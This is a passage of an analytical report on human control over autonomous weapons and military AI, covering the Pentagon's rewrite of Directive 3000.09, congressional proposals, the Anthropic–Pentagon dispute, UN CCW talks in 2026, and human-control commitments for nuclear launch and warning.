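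Views on the rewrite differ in Washington, though not entirely along party lines. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what was going into it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he fears that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text under Biden, told the same outlet that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that any policy on this technology could be outdated six months later. That is a fair argument for a yearly review, but each review is also a chance to loosen the rule without a vote in Congress.

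### What should count as an autonomous weapon?

Two proposals for the rewrite concentrate on its definitions. CSIS wants "autonomous weapon system" to cover any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent sits in a munition or is software that commands munitions. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to software that can combine the feeds from many sensors, assign targets to hundreds of drones and choose when they attack. Each drone goes where the software sends it, so officials who reviewed only the drone would miss the software that makes the decision.

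The current definition arguably already covers this case, since software that passes its choices straight to a weapon forms an autonomous weapon together with it. The CSIS wording would still improve on it by stopping a military service from presenting the drone alone as the weapon and leaving the software out of the review.

The proposal's effect on software that recommends targets to an officer is less clear. The deputy secretary of defense made one such product, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme in March 2026, and CSIS describes it as built for intelligence and targeting. The proposed definition excludes a tool that can't act without an officer's approval, because an officer who approves each target is intervening. But CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. This much broader version would probably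 include Maven, and it might include software that destroys things through a computer network, which the directive now excludes. CSIS does not discuss that exclusion. The drafters would have to choose between the two versions.

CSIS wants the wider definition, but its aim is not to slow the military down. It argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones and start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now, because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. The evidence for that urgency is somewhat weak. CSIS says at one point that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security says only that Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find and attack targets by itself, and it attributes the claim that the drone is autonomous to Ukrainian intelligence.

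Just Security argues that the existing definitions should be repaired rather than replaced. First, it calls on the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. In its example, a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then attacked individual tanks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible. Second, it calls for clarifying where AI agents fit in the definitions when they plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

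The two proposals are compatible and address different weapons. The repair to target groups would help most with loitering munitions. Widening the definition would help with command software, and Just Security itself expects that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in any single weapon. The drawback of a wider definition is that developers may update command software far more often than a missile, and under the directive a substantial change can require a new senior review. Unless the Pentagon defined "substantial", it might end up with constant reviews or with officials who approve updates with little scrutiny.

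### A doctrine and a command built for speed

The Pentagon made other plans for autonomy in 2026, before and after the president ordered the rewrite. In April it approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces fire at. The document is unclassified, but the department has not released it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report.

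The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions". Its new chapter on the future forecasts a move to a human on the loop, where AI starts the action and a person monitors it. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says that commanders remain responsible for the effects of an attack whatever tool they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

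Doctrine does not amend the directive, so an offensive weapon that started attacks by itself while a person monitored it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and would still need the senior officials' approval. But the new chapter shows what kinds of weapon those officials should expect to review.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and this statement can both be accurate, because the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But the statement is accurate only if "AI" excludes older automatic weapons such as the Phalanx gun.

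A department official went further, telling NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 itself requires a human in the loop. Senior officers had made the same mistake before, but it is more worrying while the directive is being rewritten, because officials who believe it already requires a person's approval have no reason to add that requirement.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced US Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Project Agincourt, the team planning the command, set a timetable on 30 November. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

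Sources disagree about whether Congress must authorize the new combatant command. Vincent writes that it must, by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under an existing law (10 USC 161), as he did with Space Command in 2019, and then has to notify Congress within 60 days. The second account is more convincing because it cites the law and a precedent. Congress would still have some leverage, because the Senate has to confirm the commander and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Pentagon's timetable allows for a refusal, since the planners wrote that the secretary could delegate powers he already has.

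The new command would not change what the directive requires, but its mission to field large numbers of uncrewed systems quickly would put more pressure on the officials who apply the directive. Their job includes checking whether each autonomous weapon is ready. A rival version in the Senate's defence bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing, so the organisation trying to field a weapon would also help judge whether it works.

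### How closely do AI projects follow the guidance?

Evidence about what happens inside these projects is scarce, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published some on 14 October 2026. KJZZ carried NPR's story about the audit, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

GAO surveyed ten officials who were working on ten AI projects. The projects included tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. GAO's yardstick was a set of six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. The answers were mixed:

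| What officials told GAO | Number out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| The team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Careful teams should find risks, so the six in the first row are not necessarily a bad sign. The third row is more troubling, because a supervisor can't stop a system that nobody is watching. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and those officials may not have planned that far ahead.

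The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten of them cannot show how common these problems are across the department. The figures also rest on what officials said about their own work. The audit did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09, so it does not show that four in ten US autonomous weapons break the rules. The tenets come from a memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished from a binding department instruction.

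The findings on staffing do not depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach the guidelines, but only three were filled by February 2026, and GAO judged that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the staffing problem and define the responsibilities of its AI oversight body more clearly. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

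In a January speech, Hegseth said that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about the military race, but a rule that relies on internal reviewers is much weaker when the department does not hire them.

### Turning the standard into law

A statute would be harder to undo, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed one in its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also took substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Republican majority accepted the text as part of the committee's base draft, so it had support from both parties.

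The draft would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the existing review process. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes this as essentially a ban on using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without such judgment. The draft would also ban letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon and bar the military from using the technology to track or profile people in the United States.

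Under the bill, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene or end an engagement, and take manual control if something fails. They would also have to give operators adequate data and record how they selected targets. The department would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Arms Control Association sees these requirements as an attempt to explain what human judgment means, while NOTUS reports that the bill does not detail what that judgment would look like. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the requirements cover what the machine must allow a person to do in some detail but include much less about what the person must know or decide before the machine attacks.

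Some of these duties could go further than the directive, which does not guarantee that anyone can recall a munition in flight. A strict duty to provide a means of intervention might rule out a missile built to work where communications have failed, unless the final wording made an exception. Ruling out such missiles could put the military at a real disadvantage, and it is in tension with the committee's wish to "maximize uses" of the technology.

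The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions. The president's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so little testing might get done even if Congress passes strict testing requirements.

The draft may not become law in 2026. A vote to open Senate debate on the bill failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), committee staff were negotiating a compromise by 17 November. If Congress does not pass a final act before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work begins again. The proposal might still be revived, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the committee that drafted it.

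The plan to establish the new command in law looks less certain. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts from the chair of the House Armed Services Committee.

Horowitz is relaxed about the directive's rewrite but supports legislation. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions about force into law. The strongest argument for doing so is that neither the current secretary nor a new one could then remove that role alone.

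### Can a supplier impose human control?

A company that sells AI to the military could try to impose human control through its contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried this in 2026. Its tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. In February the company and the Pentagon had a public dispute over issues that included the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

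According to Bloomberg's report in NDTV, Anthropic argued that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models could eventually resolve the first objection. The second would require a human in the loop, which is a stricter limit than Anthropic's customer, the Pentagon, sets in its own policy, Directive 3000.09.

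**The government's case** is clearest in its later policy. Under NSPM-11, no company may be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The department told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. On this view, elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, and a supplier that can switch off a tool mid-operation has taken over part of that decision. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own its command software so that a chief executive's choices can't affect it.

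The government's argument has some force. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a contract term about "fully autonomous weapons" would raise the same disputes over definition as the directive. In missile defence, officials might have only seconds to decide whether the term applied. But if officials always keep a human in the loop, as they say they do, it is hard to see how the company's condition would have restricted them at the time. It would most likely have limited their freedom to change the practice later, and the April doctrine suggests the Pentagon wants that freedom.

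NSPM-11 makes it harder for another supplier to take a similar stand, though it does not settle whether either side acted lawfully in February. It directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires them, and they must report each one to the White House. The memorandum also directs agencies to buy advanced models from several vendors so that they can replace any one vendor.

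A contract can require human control only while the buyer accepts the condition or has no alternative. If one company refuses to supply AI for a weapon that fires without approval, the Pentagon can look for another that will. Suppliers would have more influence if all the leading ones insisted on the same term, but the government could still build its own system, which NSPM-11 expressly allows. Congress could impose the condition on every supplier at once, and Bloomberg Law linked the Senate's draft to concerns from the Anthropic dispute. But that draft adopts the Pentagon's standard of appropriate human judgment rather than Anthropic's demand that a person make the final decision.

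## What have states agreed about human control of weapons?

US law and policy bind only US forces. To seek limits that would apply to other armies too, states have mainly used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm people indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, but not autonomous weapons. In September 2026 experts from the treaty's 128 parties agreed that using autonomous weapons lawfully requires "control and human judgment". In November the parties gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument on these weapons, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

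### From a campaign phrase to a UN text

Article 36, a British campaign group, began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a critique of British policy on autonomous weapons. The government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and the group wanted to know what that promise required. It used "meaningful" to rule out token control, such as having a person press a fire button whenever a light comes on.

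The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly after the CCW's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014. Two years later the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase suited diplomats because a state could support it without deciding whether somebody had to approve each shot, which also meant that it settled very little.

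The experts' 11 guiding principles of 2019 refer instead to "human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction". Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This is close to the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" because both let the amount of control vary with the situation. By September 2026 delegates were describing the agreed standard as "control and human judgment". Cuba regretted that the text did not call for meaningful control throughout a weapon's life, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting that month.

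### Three accounts of control, applied to one strike

Roff and Richard Moyes set out the four elements of Article 36's version in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and the place where they are using it. People must be able to act and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable.

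Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) sets a less demanding standard. Under it, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon, and operators must be trained to control it effectively. Operators don't have to be able to recall the weapon, since bombs and many missiles have never allowed that.

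In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

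Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition to destroy radars of one model in a valley ten kilometres across. It may search for up to two hours. Scouts reported that morning that the only radars there stood in empty fields. The commander has trained with the weapon, and tests show that it rarely mistakes another radar for this model. Jamming then cuts the radio link. After 90 minutes the munition finds a radar of the right model, which the enemy has moved next to a clinic. The explosion destroys the radar and kills patients.

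The commander probably had meaningful control on Horowitz and Scharre's account, because she made a deliberate decision, understood the weapon and had good grounds to think the attack lawful. The account does not set a time limit, though a critic could argue that two hours was too long to rely on the morning's report.

Article 36's version probably leads to the opposite conclusion. The weapon was reliable and the commander is accountable, but she could not intervene and had no accurate information about the valley when the munition struck. The group has also insisted on control over each attack, and it would question whether a two-hour search across a valley is a single attack.

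The strike meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because the commander understood the weapon and knew that she would answer for it. It fails their tracking condition, because she had reasons both to destroy the radar and to spare the patients, but the weapon could respond only to the radar.

The accounts also differ on what would have fixed the problem. A munition that could recognise a clinic and turn away would respond to both of the commander's reasons, and the two philosophers' conditions could be met without a radio link. Article 36 would still want a means of intervention. If the link had held but a bored, untrained operator had been watching, the operator would have had a chance to intervene but lacked the training that Horowitz and Scharre require.

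Tracking gives the most precise account of what went wrong, but it is hard to turn into a rule because an inspector would have to list every consideration a weapon might need to respond to and then test for each. Article 36's elements are easier to write down as limits on time, area and communications. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called users' "functional understanding" of a weapon a key component of meaningful control.

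### What the laws of war already require

Autonomous weapons are already subject to international humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs armed conflict. Its main duties apply to people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they choose:

- **Distinction.** They may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. They also may not attack people who are surrendering, or who are too badly wounded to fight.
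- **Proportionality.** They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

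Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties most fully. Its Article 36, from which the campaign group takes its name, also requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol. Much of it still binds them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as an obligation. States disagree about how much of the protocol is customary law.

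Russia argues that this law is enough. At the September meeting, its delegation said it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. Its view that the law is enough has some merit. The law already bans weapons that nobody can aim at a military target, and its duties fall on people, so a commander can't escape them by blaming software. Greater precision could also save civilians, although the delegation offered no evidence that it has.

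The argument is weaker on how much control a person must keep. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. In the example of the radar and the clinic, the law required the commander to verify her targets as far as was feasible. It doesn't specify how old her information could be, how long the munition could search for a target, or whether she could launch it knowing that jamming might prevent her from calling it off. Military lawyers could therefore disagree in good faith about whether she acted lawfully.

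States that oppose a treaty have shown that the law is unsettled. In September the United States asked for more work on how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, which suggests that states do not yet agree on the answer. A United Nations transcript shows that Turkey recorded a broader reservation just before the experts finished. Turkey accepted the word "must" in the text only as far as its own existing obligations went, and did not concede that the rules were settled customary law. So a text that mostly restates the law can still mean different things for different armies.

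Existing law seems sufficient to condemn the worst weapons, but not to establish how much human control the others need. A treaty could set a definite limit on how long a weapon operates or how large an area it covers, which would be easier to check than a duty to do what is "feasible". Agreed guidance could also narrow the disagreement, so a treaty may not be necessary. Nor would a treaty make a state comply if it already ignores its present duties.

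The law of war also applies only in armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law governs police and guards, and it allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, thinks weapons that select people as targets would probably not meet that stricter standard.

### What the main parties want, and why

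The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. The treaty would ban weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and limit, because nobody can aim such a weapon lawfully. It would also ban weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. The machine would have to recognise civilians as well as wounded or surrendering soldiers. The paper also warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons.

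For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other targets can change status. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but it might be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon finds it. This limit is sensible, but it would not have saved the patients in the clinic, because it still allows attacks on military radars. Protecting them would have required limits on area and time, or a way to stop the attack.

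The ban on targeting people is likely to be the hardest part for armies to accept. It would forbid an automatic mode that makes a border gun turret fire when a person approaches. But it would still allow an autonomous attack on a tank with a crew inside, so autonomous weapons could still kill people who were not themselves the target.

The **United States** prefers the word "judgment" because "control" can suggest that somebody steers or can recall the weapon, which is untrue of many ordinary missiles. It has also preferred voluntary rules. Its 2021 proposal for two years of work on a "code of conduct" won little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). At the September 2026 meeting, the US delegation praised the agreed passages on control and human judgment, then asked for a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice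 so that the group could keep up with fast changes in technology. That concern is reasonable, but it could justify postponing a treaty forever because the technology will keep changing.

Russia accepts that human control helps an army follow the law, but it wants each state to decide what form that control takes. That would leave no international requirement to enforce.

**China** has supported a ban in principle but defined the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper to the CCW listed five features: the weapon is lethal, runs without human intervention for its entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost no weapon that an army would want. A loitering munition with a fixed library of radar signals, for example, would fall outside the definition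 because it doesn't learn. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed China among the states that favoured new law, but "on use only". Such a law would still have allowed China to develop and build the weapons. In September 2026, the Chinese delegation supported further rule-making and a new mandate that everybody could accept, but didn't mention a treaty.

The states that want a binding treaty include Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. New Zealand argued that a treaty would create common obligations and last longer. Many of these states also think that ten years of discussion is enough. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of its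 membership.

Singapore made the best case for waiting. It also hopes for binding rules, but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective unless the states that build and use these weapons joined it.

### What the experts agreed in September

The experts had a mandate to formulate elements of an "instrument" by consensus, without deciding its legal nature. They met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch. According to Al-Monitor (2026), he said in March that the UN secretary-general's target of a binding treaty by the end of 2026 would realistically be missed. The group adopted its report on Friday 4 September, after the chairman proposed to stop the clock so that talks could continue into the night.

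The report's description of an autonomous weapon may be its most useful achievement, because the states had never agreed on one before. In den Bosch read out the agreed understanding before the final session. A weapon counts as autonomous if it *is capable of* identifying, selecting and engaging targets without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The group rejected proposals to define autonomous weapons by the purpose they were designed for.

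The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 puts more weight on intention than the chairman's reading does. Under the directive, Anduril's Altius drone might count as semi-autonomous if its makers and users intend an operator to choose each target. By the chairman's reading, it would be an autonomous weapon every time it was used, because it can reportedly attack alone. Under both texts, an operator who picks only a category of target, and not a particular formation, has left the selection to the machine.

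The report also affirms that people must exercise control and judgment to comply with the law, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Italy's delegate described this control as "direct or indirect". Turkey declared that the wording set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. The report is not binding.

Much of the detail disappeared before adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Delegates' statements, set against the December draft and the ICRC's account of the July one, show what went:

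| Subject | Earlier drafts | September report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition removed, according to Brazil and the ICRC |
| Performance | Weapons must be predictable and reliable, and their operation traceable and explainable | Requirements removed, according to Norway; Brazil and Ireland list most of the same losses |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Not included, according to Norway |
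| Legal review after modification | Required for changes with a significant impact | Not included, according to Ireland |
| Ethics | Users must give due regard to ethical considerations | Not included, according to Ireland and Cuba |
| Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | States must not make or transfer them, with narrow exceptions | Chairman removed the passage on 3 September |

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records how In den Bosch explained the last of these deletions to delegates. Some states refused the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He therefore removed the whole passage and left it for possible future negotiations.

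The most serious reported deletion is harder to confirm. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, says US and Russian delegates removed a requirement for a person to verify a target chosen by AI before a strike. Delegates at the September meeting confirmed that the wording on predictability and reliability had gone, but none of them described a lost requirement in those terms. The December draft required a person to assess the legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects" of the weapon's targeting functions, but not to verify each target. A later draft may have included that requirement, or the report may be loosely describing the passages on human assessment.

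A strict requirement to verify each target would have been a large change, because autonomous weapons would have had to wait for a person before firing. Missile-defence guns could not have met that requirement during a fast attack. Whether such checks prevent mistakes depends on how well people perform them.

The deletions don't legalize anything, since the law of war still prohibits indiscriminate attacks. But states lost an agreed account of how to apply that law to these weapons. The ICRC called this "a missed opportunity", though it still considered the report a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

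### A vote in New York and a deadlock in Geneva

In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC said 163 states supported it, according to A News. That is seven more than in the committee's previous vote, in 2025, which was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). October's figure is not a record for the subject, because the full Assembly passed the 2025 text by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

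These votes are good evidence of what most governments will support in public, but they aren't binding. The General Assembly decides by majority, whereas the CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block the other 127.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They wanted states to agree on a treaty within a year, reports RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, drawing on The Guardian. The United States proposed spending five years on agreeing the mandate alone.

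The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible. The conference president told reporters that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The new mandate goes a little further than the last one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the experts still have to agree by consensus, so any state that opposes binding rules can block them again in 2028.

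Reports differ on who prevented a stronger result:

- The News International's *'Killer robots'* reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, and lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules that around 100 countries supported.
- The Guardian put most of the blame on Russia. In the version relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats accused the Russians of stalling from the first day and acting in bad faith, while the Americans looked for a consensus text but would not accept a binding treaty. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. China and Iran were among those who supported a new protocol or were open to one.
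- The Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited by Yeni Şafak, named both the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement.
- The Associated Press reported that campaigners blamed major military powers, including Russia and the United States, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

These accounts are mostly consistent if one distinguishes opposing a treaty from obstructing the meeting. Russia seems to have done both. The United States opposed binding rules but helped to reach the compromise. France's position is less clear. Its delegate said in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but he did not specify a binding one and may have meant a voluntary text. Turkey clearly stated in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. A treaty mandate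 would therefore probably have failed even if Russia had dropped its objections.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. No single opponent could then block the text. Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty told The Guardian that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and several European states have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. Such a treaty could still restrict its members' armies and set a standard for judging others, but it would not legally bind states that refused to join.

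## What rules keep people in control of nuclear weapons and nuclear sites?

States that disagree about human control of drones and missiles have found it easier to support human control of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have both affirmed that people must control the decision to use them. One reason is that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and the other side might retaliate before anyone discovered the mistake. Another is the history of false warnings. In November 1979, US warning screens showed a huge Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false reports of incoming missiles.

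### The 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the system mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

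These facts are well established, but how Petrov reached his judgment and how much depended on it are less certain. The main source for his reasoning is interviews he gave years later. He said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that he was not sure he was right.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that a retaliatory strike would have needed confirmation from several sources, including ground radar. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported the alarm as a real attack, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war can't be confirmed. The episode is still good evidence that a person can catch a machine's error by using knowledge from outside the machine, but weaker evidence that a person usually will.

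### What governments have promised about launch

The broadest US commitment is in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. Such reviews are the Pentagon's primary statement of nuclear policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review*. The 2022 review commits the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order to the warnings and assessments that reach the president. The review doesn't list the critical actions, and it doesn't stop AI from analysing satellite data as long as a person has a role in the assessment.

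The review is policy, not law, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration still holds to the 2022 commitment.

President Biden and President Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never said this before.

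This was one sentence in a meeting summary, not a treaty. It defines no terms, gives neither country a way to check on the other, and does not include Russia. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warning that might prompt that decision.

The United States Congress included a statement of policy in its defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section names three safeguards: how weapons systems function, the checks that a message comes from the command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

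Section 1638 is a statute, so a president can't repeal it by memorandum. But it contains no penalty, reporting duty or approval process. Its third safeguard is also narrower than the 2022 review, because it covers carrying out the president's decision but not the information used to make it.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while keeping final authorisation under human control. The section's text is less definite on both points. It supports AI that could strengthen the *security* of early-warning networks, which might only mean detecting intruders on them, and it neither supports nor forbids using AI to judge whether an attack is under way. Its phrase "should not compromise" is weaker than a ban on automated launch.

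The Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would add such a ban, but it is not yet law. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security does not impose one.

### Advice and warning

All of these commitments allow AI to influence the decision. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, reports that 40 missiles are approaching, and gives the president three options, with one marked as best. An officer confirms that the screen shows an attack. The president chooses the marked option within four minutes, and crews carry out the order.

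A person made the decision, which satisfies the statement by Biden and Xi, and people carried it out, in line with section 1638. The 2022 review also requires a human in the assessment, and the officer arguably meets that requirement, even if the officer knew only what the software displayed. The US has long sought confirmation of warnings from both satellites and radar, because one fault is unlikely to affect both. Software that merges the two into a single result could weaken that protection without breaking any of the three commitments.

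Short decision time makes this worse. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review argued that sensors would detect an attack early enough for the president to deliberate, and that the president could wait because US forces could withstand a first strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* gives the administration some credit for the second point but objects that the president could still have only ten minutes to decide. AI might help by delivering a reliable assessment sooner, but it might also leave the president with an answer that seems certain and no time to question it.

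Congress addressed warning systems more directly in the defence act for fiscal 2022, which ordered a "failsafe" review of them along with nuclear weapons and command systems. According to NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks and had long called for the review, it is meant to reduce the chance of a blunder or miscalculation, particularly one caused by a cyberattack. Reviewers can find systems that depend on a single sensor or program, a weakness that a general promise of human control does not reveal.

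### Two people and a code

Other controls govern access to the weapons themselves. Under the US military's **two-person rule**, at least two authorised people must be present for any task that gives access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised.

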